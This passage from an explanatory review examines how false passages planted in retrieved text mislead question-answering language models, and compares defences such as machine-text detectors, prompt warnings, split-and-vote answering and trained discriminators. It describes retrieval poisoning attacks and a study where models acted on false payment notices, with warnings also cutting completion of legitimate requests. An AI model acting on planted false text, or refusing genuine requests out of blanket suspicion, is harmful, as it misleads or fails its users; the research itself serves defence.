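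The 28 errors with genuine passages are harder to explain. Yigit-Sert suggests that these passages, which BM25 retrieved from Wikipedia, may have contained noise or incomplete evidence. If so, much of the apparent susceptibility to misinformation in this test is a response to unhelpful text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) reports that the accuracy of every method tested on Llama 3.3 70B fell as the number of false documents increased.

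### Detecting machine-written text

Another defence is to remove the fakes before the reader receives them. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish GPT-3.5's passages from human ones. They trained it on 12,000 passages that DPR retrieved for four fifths of the Natural Questions items and tested it on 3,000 passages from the remaining fifth. Because a defender usually has no examples of the attacker's work, they also trained a version on 12,000 texts from an existing collection of Wikipedia introductions, some genuine and some completed by GPT-3.

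The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Fakes to detect | Detector trained on similar fakes | Detector trained on GPT-3's Wikipedia introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting articles | 99.7% | 64.8% |
| Revised articles | 91.4% | 50.7% |
| Restated answers | 99.8% | 52.6% |

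Revised articles were the hardest to detect in both cases, which makes sense because people had written most of the words. More surprisingly, the detector trained on other text did barely better than chance on restated answers, even though a list of ten near-identical sentences looks nothing like an encyclopedia article. It had presumably learned only how GPT-3 writes Wikipedia introductions. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in newer detectors, many of which rely on stylistic habits of their training dataset. That paper's own detector reached an F1 score of 97.34% on a standard benchmark.

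People did not do much better. Three college students each rated 100 documents, and their accuracy in telling GPT-3.5's misinformation from Wikipedia text averaged 57%. They improved considerably in the second half, so Pan and colleagues think 57% may overstate how well an unpractised reader can do.

Pan and colleagues do not report an exact-match score for a system that filters its passages with the detector, so the benefit to question answering is unknown. The detector classifies passages by whether a person or a language model wrote them, not by whether they are true. The two distinctions nearly coincided in these collections, because the genuine text dated from 2018 or 2020 and almost all the machine-written text came from the experimenters.

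On the web, AI-written text and false text no longer coincide. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, from a sample of 5.1 million pages, that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The share was lowest on the best-connected sites. It may be higher among pages that chatbots cite. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a detector classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Neither figure measures how much of the text is false. A filter that removed all such pages would discard much accurate text and keep every falsehood written by people.

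It would probably discard accurate human text as well. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that predictability is the only signal that helps a detector with text from unfamiliar generators, and that polished human prose is predictable too. At equal length, 87% to 98% of the output of 2025 commercial models was more predictable than the median piece of professional journalism. The detectors studied often rated formal human essays as more machine-like than machine text generated with settings that make it less predictable. Encyclopedias and newspapers, the sources a question-answering system most needs, are written in this formal, polished style.

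### Warning the reader

Pan and colleagues also tried adding a warning to GPT-3.5's prompt that a small part of the passages might be misleading. They wrote five versions using ChatGPT and averaged the results. They tested this defence and the voting described below on 300 of the Natural Questions items, with DPR as the retriever.

| Fakes added | No defence | Warning (average of five) | Voting |
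|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting articles | 30.07% | 32.53% | 33.33% |
| Revised articles | 27.33% | 25.47% | 30.67% |
| Restated answers | 23.67% | 23.67% | 29.00% |

For the three kinds of fake passage, the warning changed exact match by +8%, −7% and 0% relative to no defence. The average score was 27.2% with the warning and 27.0% without it. The wording of the warning made little difference, as the best version averaged 28.2% and the worst 26.3%.

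The study's caption describes the column without a defence as FiD with 50 passages, but the three figures are identical to GPT-3.5's scores with ten passages in the main experiment, where FiD's were 42.27%, 42.80% and 30.53%, so the caption must be wrong. The figures also seem to come from all 1,500 questions instead of the 300 used for the defences. A score of 30.07% is 451 correct answers out of 1,500, and no whole number of answers out of 300 gives that percentage. The score on a random 300 questions would often differ from the score on the full set by two or three points, so chance alone may explain the gain of 2.5 points and the loss of 1.9.

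The warning gave GPT-3.5 no way to tell which passages were false, and no instruction about what to do if it suspected one. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) added such an instruction, telling models to answer from their own knowledge if the document seemed to contain incorrect information. On multiple-choice questions from Natural Questions, this reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer by 69.1 percentage points and GPT-4o mini by 20.1, according to the text, though a chart of the same results labels these figures as percentage changes. The rate hardly changed for four open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

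Distrust could do no harm in that test, because each model saw only one document, which was always false, and the researchers counted only questions that the model could answer without it. When some documents are true, a warning may make a model reject those too. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, measured this effect in a different task. They gave five models false notices, such as a request to make a payment, and simulated tools for acting on them. Each false notice had a legitimate counterpart.

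A short warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 29% of the false notices without the warning and 7% with it, but its rate of completing legitimate requests fell from 89% to 48%. The tradeoff was better for Gemma 2 27B, whose harmful actions fell from 72% to 52% while its legitimate ones fell only from 99% to 92%. Both models had rated each notice's credibility before acting. This step also protected against false notices, since harmful actions rose by 15 points on average across the five models when Kanaan and colleagues left it out. Answering a factual question is a different task from making a payment, but a reader that becomes more suspicious of every passage faces the same tradeoff between resisting false passages and using true ones.

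### Dividing the passages and voting

Pan and colleagues' most successful defence on GPT-3.5 was to keep the passages apart. They sorted the retrieved passages into k groups by relevance, had GPT-3.5 answer the question from each group separately, and took the most common answer. If a₁ to a_k are the answers from the groups, the system returns the answer a that maximises

V(a) = Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if group i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise. They report the best arrangement from preliminary trials, with five groups of ten passages.

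Suppose a restated answer supplies two fake passages about Fauci, and both land in the first of five groups. GPT-3.5 may answer "50 percent" for that group, but the other four contain no fakes. If two of those groups produce "70 percent" and the other two each produce a different answer, the correct answer wins by two votes to one. In a single prompt, the fakes would have competed directly with every true passage. The method can still fail if only one group contains the correct answer, or if the attacker plants enough text to reach several groups. It may also split votes between "70 percent" and "70%" unless the system treats them as the same answer.

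Voting raised exact match by 11% for supporting articles, 12% for revised articles and 23% for restated answers, which is 3.3 to 5.3 points. The baseline is again uncertain, and choosing the best arrangement probably overstates the gain a little. Comparing voting with the warning is safer, assuming Pan and colleagues used the same 300 questions for both. Voting scored 0.8 points higher than the warning for supporting articles and more than 5 points higher for each of the others.

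However, the vote explains only part of the gain. With voting, GPT-3.5 read 50 passages across five prompts instead of ten in one, so it had more chances to find a correct passage. A fair control would put all 50 passages in a single prompt, but that would have exceeded the model's input limit. Five prompts also cost about five times as much as one, which Pan and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to large-scale use.

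*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) develops the same idea into RobustRAG, which answers from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers. The method was designed to provide a guarantee, not just a better average. If each passage belongs to only one group, a few false passages can affect only a few of the separate answers, so for some questions it is possible to prove that they cannot change the result. Combining the answers is the difficult step, because models can phrase the same answer in many ways and answers from corrupted groups can still interfere.

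## Teaching a reader to spot altered passages

Pan and colleagues used a detector for machine-written text but never passed its results to a reader. Hong and colleagues trained FiD itself to recognise altered passages while it learned to answer questions. They also prompted GPT-3.5 to identify the altered passages, and in another test they told it which ones FiD had flagged. FiD and GPT-3.5 received the same five passages per question.

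### Scores with the same five passages

The test used the 1,830 Natural Questions items for which at least one of DPR's top five passages contained an answer that the entity-substitution program could replace. In some of these passages, the program replaced the answer with a random one of the same type. The FiD model was the smaller version, with 220 million parameters. The table gives exact-match scores.

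| Passages altered | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 told to find altered passages | GPT-3.5 given FiD's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| 15% | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.0% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 37.8% | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| 35% | 30.6% | 36.4% | 24.2% | 26.8% | 28.6% |

At the highest level, FiD lost 52% of its correct answers and GPT-3.5 lost 55%, so with equal evidence the two were about equally vulnerable to swapped names, despite GPT-3.5's far broader training. Without any passages, GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% and FiD 14.7%. GPT-3.5 would therefore have done much better at the 35% level by ignoring the passages. FiD still gained from reading them because it could answer so few questions from memory.

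### What "35% altered" means

The percentages are shares of all passages, including those that could not be altered because they do not mention an answer. Hong and colleagues report in an appendix that the program could alter only 50.67% of the 9,150 test passages. At the level labelled 35%, it altered 3,471 passages, which is 38% of the total but 75% of those that contained the answer. The same level is a milder test on TriviaQA, because more passages there contain the answer.

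| Label | Answer-bearing passages altered, Natural Questions | Answer-bearing passages altered, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 22% |
| 25% | 50% | 37% |
| 35% | 75% | 52% |

Natural Questions items had an average of 2.5 passages containing the answer. At the 35% level, the program altered an average of 1.9 of these and left 0.6 intact, so many questions had no correct passage. If the program selected passages independently, the chance that it altered all n of a question's answer-bearing passages was 0.75ⁿ, which is 75% for one passage and 24% for five. Given the average of 2.5, between 49% and 55% of the questions would have lost every correct passage.

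Hong and colleagues say scores fell even when the readers had correct passages, but at the 35% level only about half the questions can still have had one. Even a reader that always preferred a true passage to a false one would have lost much of its score there. The 15% level is a better test of how readers handle a contradiction, since only 5% to 18% of the questions lost every correct passage. At that level, FiD lost a quarter of its correct answers and GPT-3.5 lost 15%. The missing passages might explain GPT-3.5's loss, but FiD's loss was too large for them to explain. The researchers do not report how often the wrong answer was the substituted name, so it is unclear how many errors came from copying it.

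### How the discriminator works

Hong and colleagues attached a discriminator, a classifier that detects altered passages, to FiD's encoder. It is a single-layer neural network that takes the encoder's vectors for passage m and outputs p_m, the probability that the passage is altered. They considered one layer enough because the encoder before it does most of the processing.

They trained the encoder, decoder and discriminator together by minimising the sum of three losses, each a measure of error:

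L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

The first is the usual loss for question answering, where y is the correct answer and H holds the vectors for all the passages:

L_qa = −log P(y | H)

The second, binary cross-entropy, penalises the discriminator for each passage it misjudges. The label t_m is 1 if passage m is altered and 0 if it is not, and M is the number of passages:

L_bce = −(1/M) Σ [t_m log p_m + (1 − t_m) log(1 − p_m)], summed over all passages m

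The third is a contrastive loss, which compares the passages for one question with each other:

L_contra = −log ( Σ exp(p_m) over altered passages / Σ exp(p_m) over all passages )

L_contra is meant to keep unaltered passages, which are usually the majority, from dominating the training. Suppose one of five passages is altered and the discriminator rates each of them 50% likely to be the altered one. L_bce is then 0.69 and L_contra is 1.61. The discriminator can lower L_bce to 0.50 by rating every passage at 20%, even though it still cannot tell them apart. L_contra stays at 1.61 in that case, but falls to 1.03 if the discriminator rates the altered passage at 90% and the others at 10%.

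The training can affect the answer only by changing the model's weights, because FiD does not delete the passages that the discriminator flags and its decoder never receives the probabilities. The encoder has to put signs of alteration into its vectors to lower L_bce and L_contra, and the decoder has to learn to use those signs to lower L_qa. In one of the two questions that Hong and colleagues use to illustrate the effect, the program had replaced "Gorsuch" with "Perez Hilton". The ordinary FiD's decoder attended to the false name, while the decoder trained with the discriminator attended to the true one.

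The researchers trained a separate model for each level of alteration, with up to 50 passages per question, and altered a fresh random selection of answer-bearing passages each time. The model for the 35% test was therefore trained on passages altered at the same rate. They defend this by arguing that an operator could sample the web to find out how much of it is misleading. But the operator would also need to identify the misleading passages in the sample, which is the harder part of the problem.

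### What the discriminator added to FiD

The discriminator raised FiD's score by 4.1 to 5.8 points when some passages were altered and barely lowered it when none were. At the 35% level, it recovered 5.8 of the 32.7 points FiD lost. Even a perfect discriminator could not have recovered all the lost points, because about half the questions had no correct passage left at that level.

Hong and colleagues tested how much each loss contributed, using 256 development questions. The table gives averages over the three levels of alteration. F1 measures how well the discriminator identified altered passages.

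| Training | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 38.2% | – |
| L_qa + L_bce | 43.0% | 77.3% |
| L_qa + L_contra | 42.6% | 68.5% |
| All three losses | 44.3% | 77.2% |

They chose the version with all three losses. But it beat the version without L_contra by only 1.3 points, which is about three questions at each level, and they trained each model only once. At the 25% level, the version without L_bce scored highest. The gain of 4 to 6 points over the ordinary FiD is better supported, because it appears in every version and again on the much larger test set.

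The version without L_bce detected altered passages much less accurately than the version without L_contra, yet it answered almost as many questions correctly. Part of the gain may therefore have come from something other than detection. The models with discriminators were trained to answer questions from sets of passages that included altered ones, and this training could have helped even without a discriminator. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the ordinary FiD was also trained on altered passages. If it was not, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the discriminator from the effect of that training.

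### Asking GPT-3.5 to name the altered passages

The researchers could not retrain GPT-3.5, so they changed its prompt. They added an instruction to find and ignore any passages that might contain wrong information. To the worked example about the periodic table, they added a line stating that passages 3 and 5 were altered and that the answer came from passages 1, 2 and 4. GPT-3.5 then had to write a similar line for the test question before answering it.

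In the other version, the system filled in this line with the predictions of FiD's discriminator, and GPT-3.5 wrote only the answer. The flagged passages stayed in the prompt, so GPT-3.5 could still use them.

Hong and colleagues compared the two as detectors by measuring precision (the share of flagged passages that were altered) and recall (the share of altered passages that were flagged). Flagging passages at random would give a precision equal to the share of passages altered, which is shown in the second column.

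| Label | Passages actually altered | GPT-3.5, precision | GPT-3.5, recall | FiD's discriminator, precision | FiD's discriminator, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 51.2% | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| 25% | 25.2% | 32.3% | 51.0% | 95.8% | 64.8% |
| 35% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 50.5% | 97.1% | 69.5% |

At the 25% level, there were about 297 unaltered passages for every 100 altered ones. FiD's discriminator flagged 65 of the altered passages and 3 of the unaltered ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 51 of the altered passages and 107 of the unaltered ones, so two thirds of the passages it flagged were unaltered. Its precision was only 7 points higher than that of random guessing.

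The share of passages GPT-3.5 flagged also hardly changed with the share that were altered. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 37% of all passages when 15% were altered and 44% when 38% were altered, or roughly two of the five passages each time. It may have been imitating the worked examples more than judging the passages. It did worse than a crude rule that flags every passage stating an answer, true or false. At the 25% level, half of such passages were altered, so the rule would catch every altered passage with a precision of 50%. GPT-3.5 must have flagged many passages that said nothing about the answer, perhaps because it treated irrelevant passages as wrong.

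The instruction therefore did little to improve its answers. On average over the four levels, it raised exact match by 1.2 points on the test questions and lowered it by 1.9 on the 256 development questions. FiD's verdicts helped more, raising the test score by 3.1 to 4.4 points. But the 3.1-point gain came when no passage was altered, so some of the gain at the other levels may also have come from adding a line to the prompt, regardless of its content.

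Even with FiD's verdicts, GPT-3.5 scored only 28.6% at the 35% level, well below the 36.8% it scored with no passages. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the altered passages that the discriminator missed and to GPT-3.5's strong tendency to follow its prompt. The first explanation fits the numbers well, since the discriminator missed an average of 0.58 altered passages per question at that level, and only 0.64 correct ones remained. Naming some passages as altered also implies that the rest are sound, so GPT-3.5 may have trusted the missed ones more.

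The discriminator's verdicts narrowed the gap between GPT-3.5's best and worst scores across different choices of worked example. FiD with its discriminator still scored higher than GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions at every level. Hong and colleagues argue that combining a discriminator with GPT-3.5 is useful when few questions with answers exist for training a reader. A program can easily produce altered passages to train the discriminator, and GPT-3.5 needs only a few examples to answer.

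### The same discriminator on TriviaQA

Hong and colleagues also tested whether FiD's discriminator worked on TriviaQA after training only on Natural Questions. On the full test set, it raised FiD's average score from 52.6% to 57.0%. It also helped GPT-3.5 on 256 development questions. At the 35% level, GPT-3.5 scored 58.6% with the passages alone and 65.2% with FiD's verdicts added, slightly more than the 64.1% it scored with no passages.

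On those development questions, the discriminator's recall was about 58% at all three levels, and its precision ranged from 80% to 94%. The researchers take the gains as evidence that the discriminator does not depend on shortcuts or memorised material. The gains do make memorised questions an unlikely explanation, but shortcuts remain possible because the same program altered the passages in both datasets and would have left the same kinds of traces.

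### Why swapped names leave clues

Some of these traces are easy to see. In the passage on the Buffalo Bills' 1995 season, the program replaced every "1995" with another date from the dataset, which produced "the between 1652 and 1674 Bills won the AFC East". In an article on the actor Joe Spano, it put Jaeden Lieberher's name in the first sentence, but the next sentence still begins with "Spano". Another passage places Mid Glamorgan, a former Welsh county, in Lake Erie. Hong and colleagues inspected a sample of altered passages and found that the new name clashed with the surrounding text in 27.5% of them.

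They worried that a discriminator trained on such text would learn to rely on these clashes, so they created MacNoise, a dataset of passages rewritten by language models. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrote the training passages, and the more capable GPT-4 rewrote the test passages. They prompted each model to change the answer in the passage while keeping the passage relevant to the question and similar in length. The model could replace names, negate a sentence or rewrite the whole passage.

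GPT-4 usually made the rest of the passage fit the false answer. The swapping program had credited Victoria's Secret to Patrick Denham "and his wife Gaye Raymond". GPT-4 credited it to John Thompson, changed his wife's name to Gaye Thompson to match, and then told the story of John's embarrassment in a department store. For the southernmost point of Canada, it replaced Middle Island with "South Point Island", which sounds like it could be in Lake Erie.

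Hong and colleagues found no clashes of this kind in a sample of 146 altered passages. GPT-4 made small changes around the new answer in 45% of the passages, replaced only the name in 24%, rewrote most of the text in 22% and added supporting sentences in 9%. However, 8% of the passages did not contradict the correct answer.

### Results on MacNoise

The table gives exact match scores on 256 development questions from Natural Questions. With no passages, FiD scored 12.1% and GPT-3.5 scored 32.0%.

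| Passages altered | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 told to find altered passages | GPT-3.5 given FiD's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| 15% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 28.5% | 36.3% | 37.1% |
| 25% | 39.1% | 41.4% | 23.8% | 28.5% | 30.1% |
| 35% | 28.5% | 30.1% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

GPT-3.5's score fell by 34.4 points, from 50.4% to 16.0%. In their slides, Hong and colleagues compare this with a fall of 27.7 points on the same questions with swapped names. The result at the 15% level is more telling, because GPT-3.5 lost 43% of its correct answers although most questions still had a correct passage. This is strong evidence that it adopted false answers, or at least abandoned true ones, despite having correct text.

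FiD was no more vulnerable to GPT-4's passages than to swapped names. At the 35% level, it scored 28.5% with GPT-4's passages and 28.1% with swapped names, and at the 15% level it did better with GPT-4's passages. MacNoise was therefore harder only for GPT-3.5. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the coherence of a false passage doesn't affect FiD, while coherent false passages mislead larger models more easily.

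GPT-3.5 could barely identify the altered passages. Its precision was 18%, 26% and 38% at the three levels, less than 3 points above random guessing each time. Yet instructing it to find them raised its score by 7.8 points at the 15% level, and its guesses were too inaccurate to explain that gain. The warning may have made it rely more on memory, or writing a line about the passages before answering may have helped. Pan and colleagues' warning, which didn't ask for such a line, made almost no difference on average.

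The discriminator's results for FiD are harder to explain. Averaged over all four levels, it raised FiD's score by only 1.3 points on Natural Questions, compared with 4.7 for swapped names on the same questions. It raised the score by 5.6 points on TriviaQA, even though Hong and colleagues had trained it only on Natural Questions. At the 35% level there, the score rose 12.2 points, from 35.9% to 48.1%.

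The discriminator detected 63% to 69% of GPT-4's passages on Natural Questions but only 42% to 53% on TriviaQA, so better detection does not explain the larger gain on TriviaQA. The number of correct passages left may be part of the explanation. At the 35% level, about 1.6 unaltered passages containing the answer remained per TriviaQA question, compared with 0.6 on Natural Questions, so a reader that avoided the false passages had more correct ones to use. But at the 15% level on Natural Questions, about 1.7 remained and the gain was still only 1.2 points.

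On Natural Questions, the encoder's vectors evidently let the discriminator identify most of the altered passages, with a precision above 96%, but the decoder made little use of that information. GPT-3.5 gained more from the written verdicts, 5.3 points on average, though the instruction alone accounted for 3.6 of these. Hong and colleagues did not test the simpler alternative of removing flagged passages before FiD's decoder reads them.

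### Swapped names and rewritten passages together

Hong and colleagues also trained three discriminators, one on swapped names, one on MacNoise and one on both, and tested each on both kinds of alteration. The third could handle both kinds. They conclude that a system facing both needs training on both, which implies that training on one kind was not enough for the other.

A discriminator that had learned to recognise false statements in general should be less affected by how a passage was altered. Detectors of machine-written text are also weaker on text from unfamiliar generators, and Chen and colleagues' calibrator, trained on random substitutions, failed on genuine conflicts.

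The TriviaQA results also suggest that the discriminator relied mainly on traces of editing. To recognise a false answer by its content, it would need some knowledge of the true one. It could not get this from the other passages, because FiD's encoder processes each passage separately, so it would have to rely on what the model remembered from training. FiD answered only 4.3% of the TriviaQA development questions without passages, yet the discriminator caught about 58% of the swapped names on the same set of questions, with few false alarms. Recognising a wrong answer is easier than producing the right one, so 4.3% understates what the model knew, but memory seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

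A model can often detect a random substitute without knowing the true answer. The discriminator also reads the question, so it could learn that "between 1652 and 1674" is an unlikely answer to a question about American football. Judging plausibility is more useful than spotting grammatical slips, but it would still fail against false answers chosen to be plausible, like those Pan and colleagues produced with GPT-3.5.

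GPT-4's passages contain fewer contradictions, but they have other signs of alteration. The prompt asked for text "in a completely different style than the original document". The rewritten passages in the sample were also longer, averaging 123 units of length against 106 for those with swapped names. Genuine passages in this collection tend to break off mid-sentence, because Karpukhin and colleagues cut Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words, whereas GPT-4's versions of the passages about the Bills, Victoria's Secret and Joe Spano all end with a complete sentence. A discriminator could learn any of these differences without learning anything about the passages' subjects. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages from the same prompt, so they probably had many of the same signs.

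Hong and colleagues acknowledge that MacNoise is still synthetic and may contain artefacts, but they did not test how much the discriminator depends on them. One test would be to have GPT-4 rewrite passages in the same style while keeping the correct answer. If the discriminator flagged these passages, it would be detecting rewriting rather than falsehood. Another test would use unaltered Wikipedia passages that were already wrong or out of date when the collection was made. The training data labelled every passage the experimenters had left alone as unaltered, whether or not it was true, so training would not have taught the discriminator to flag these.

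## Why training on clean passages may teach a reader to trust them

Hong and colleagues trained their discriminator on labels that marked each altered passage, but an ordinary FiD gets no such labels. Izacard and Grave trained FiD with the question-answering loss alone, −log P(y | q, p₁, …, p_N). This loss falls whenever the model gives the accepted answer y a higher probability, no matter how it found that answer. That lends some support to Pan and colleagues' untested explanation that clean training data makes readers vulnerable.

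The answers in Natural Questions and the retrieved passages both come from Wikipedia, so a passage that is about the right subject and states an answer nearly always states the accepted one. Exceptions, such as passages with outdated figures, are probably rare. The reader can therefore do almost as well as possible by copying the answer from the passage that best matches the question.

FiD does learn to reject some answers, because many retrieved passages are about the wrong subject and copying from them raises the loss. It has little chance to learn to reject a false answer in a passage about the right subject. A simplified model shows why. Suppose the decoder scores passage i as sᵢ + w·rᵢ, where sᵢ measures how well the passage matches the question, rᵢ is some sign of its reliability, and w is the weight the model gives to that sign. The passage's share of the attention is

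exp(sᵢ + w·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + w·rⱼ)

If every training passage is equally reliable, r is the same for all of them, and the factor exp(w·r) cancels. The loss then does not depend on w, so its gradient with respect to w is zero. The model can still learn from signs that do vary. For example, an answer that several passages repeat is presumably correct more often than one that appears once, so FiD may learn to favour repeated answers, which an attacker can also supply.

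### A constructed example

In this example with invented numbers, a reader always copies its answer from the best-matching passage and is right 95% of the time when that passage is true. If 30% of the passages it copies from are false, its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 95% = 66.5%.

A more cautious reader checks each passage first. It rejects 60% of the false passages, but also 5% of the true ones. Whenever it rejects a passage, it answers from memory and is right 40% of the time.

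| Share of passages that are false | Copying reader | Cautious reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 71.8% |

Training on clean passages would favour a reader that copies from them, even if the model is capable of caution, because caution helps only when more than about 10% of the passages are false.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this. If π is the share of passages that are right, and only this share changes between one use and another, the score of any reader with a fixed policy is

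S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0)

For the copying reader, S(1) is 95% and S(0) is zero. A reader that knows π and adjusts to it can do at least as well as the copying reader at every value of π. In these terms, training on clean passages teaches a reader to act as if π were close to 1.

### Small models trained with and without contradictions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, tested the effect of clean text directly, though not on FiD. They trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people. Each training document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. Afterwards, they gave each model a biography with false details about someone from its training data and asked it for the facts.

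When the paragraphs in training always agreed, the model consistently followed the false biography, even where it was highly confident of the true fact. When Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the facts in the leading paragraphs with random alternatives and left the later paragraphs unchanged, the model came to favor its memory over the biography as training went on. They suggest that the contradictions limit how often copying succeeds, so memory becomes the better source once the model can recall a fact more reliably than that.

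By the end of training, the contradictions had also made the models worse at reading true biographies of people they had never encountered. The table gives their accuracy on questions about these people.

| Facts contradicted in training | Everyone mentioned equally often | A few people mentioned often, most rarely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

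The uneven mix helped, probably because the model still had to use the text for people it had rarely encountered. With this mix and 1% contradictions, the model learned to rely on its memory for the people it had encountered most often and on the text for those it had encountered least.

These models learned how much to trust a text compared with their own memory. The false details were random and nothing else marked them, so the models did not learn to recognise a false text from its content. The experiment also concerns a text that contradicts memory, so it provides little evidence about how a model chooses between two passages on an unfamiliar fact.

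Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to FiD's history. They took a model that had learned from biographies with 1% contradictions and trained it briefly on clean ones, which reduced its preference for memory. Conversely, a model first trained on clean biographies relied more on memory where it was confident after brief training with contradictions. T5's training resembled the first model's, since it learned from web text before Izacard and Grave fine-tuned it on questions with mostly sound passages. This similarity supports the argument about FiD, but Kim and colleagues' models had eight layers and read artificial biographies.

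### Passage quality in FiD's training

In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) trained copies of FiD, each with 220 million parameters, on different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages. They defined context quality as the share of passages that were relevant. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained the accepted answer and a separate question-answering model could find that answer in it.

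The table gives exact match on Natural Questions. Every question had ten passages, in both training and testing.

| Relevant passages in training | Tested with 1 relevant | Tested with 2 relevant | Tested with 3 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 85.5% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 83.4% | 93.0% |

Each model outperformed the others on the mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages it had trained on. When only one relevant passage was available, the model trained with three scored almost 16 points lower than the model trained with one. The share of relevant passages in training mattered much more than the total number of passages.

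FiD also spread its attention more evenly over the passages when the quality in training was higher. With three relevant passages out of ten, the model trained on three gave them 47.4% of its attention in the ninth of the decoder's twelve layers, and the model trained on one gave them 56.3%. With three relevant passages out of sixty, the figures were 11.3% and 21.8%. Perfectly even attention would give 30% and 5%. When Akimoto and colleagues forced all the models to divide their attention between relevant and irrelevant passages in the same ratio, the gaps between their scores shrank, so attention explains part of the effect.

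This shows that FiD adapts to the mixture of passages in its training, which must be true for the argument to hold. But every relevant passage in the study stated the accepted answer, and no irrelevant passage contained it, so the study tests whether FiD can pick out relevant passages, not true ones. It's also unclear which pattern of attention would resist false passages better. A selective reader might rely on one false passage that closely matches the question, while a reader with more even attention might use more of the true ones.

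A direct test would be to train several copies of FiD on the same questions and accepted answers, giving each a different share of false passages, and compare them on contradictory passages. Hong and colleagues came close when they trained FiD on altered passages, but they added a discriminator at the same time.

### The same false passage with opposite targets

Training on false passages does not necessarily make a reader more sceptical. In one such passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan. Longpre and colleagues' remedy would make "Taiwan" the correct answer, so the loss would fall as the reader believes the passage. Hong and colleagues' training would keep "Germany" as the correct answer, so the loss would fall as the reader resists it.

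Training rewards a reader for copying from a passage when the copied answer matches the target answer, whether or not it is true. "Clean" in Pan and colleagues' explanation should therefore mean that passages agree with the target answers. Relatedly, *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that informative text in the training context shifts a model from learning facts in its parameters towards relying on the context.

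The two remedies conflict in practice. After an election, an updated passage and a forged one both contradict what the reader learned in training. Training on substituted passages teaches the reader to accept both, while training it to keep the original answer could teach it to reject both, unless something in the passages distinguishes them.

### GPT-3.5 and obedience to the prompt

The argument applies less well to GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained it on a broad mixture of text, much of it from the web, where documents contradict each other and sometimes themselves. The experimenters also didn't fine-tune it to copy answers from Wikipedia. According to Kim and colleagues, such a model should keep to facts it has learned well. But given the same five passages as FiD, GPT-3.5 lost about the same share of its correct answers when names were swapped.

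A rival explanation is that GPT-3.5 was following its prompt. OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions, and someone who puts passages above a question usually wants an answer based on them. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of training on two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. They compared each model with a version trained on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses. The texts used in the comparison contradicted what the models had learned.

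| Model | Answers from memory, before and after | Answers from the text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% → 18.3% | 5.3% → 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% → 21.4% | 38.9% → 71.6% |

Instruction tuning reversed the preference in both models, which makes it a plausible cause of GPT-3.5's behaviour, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the comparison on GPT-3.5 itself. The effect may depend on the training data. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Goyal and colleagues that instruction tuning can reduce a model's reliance on the text when it conflicts with what the model has memorised.

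If models follow a false passage because they are obeying the instruction, changing the instruction should change the answer. It did in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, though recent models still sometimes followed the false sentence when told to answer from their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that contradictory passages lowered performance even on tasks that needed only the model's own knowledge, and lowered it more when the passages were plausible. So passages seem to have some influence even when the task gives the model no reason to use them.

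An instruction to use the passages also explains only why a model prefers a passage to its memory. It favours neither passage when a true one and a false one are in the same prompt, so it cannot fully explain why GPT-3.5 did so badly on GPT-4's rewritten passages even when most questions still had a correct passage.

The two explanations may overlap. Kim and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuning data typically encourages a model to keep to the text it is given. If the supplied text in those examples is nearly always right, GPT-3.5 may have had clean training similar to FiD's, but at a later stage. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the data.

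### How far a passage moves an answer

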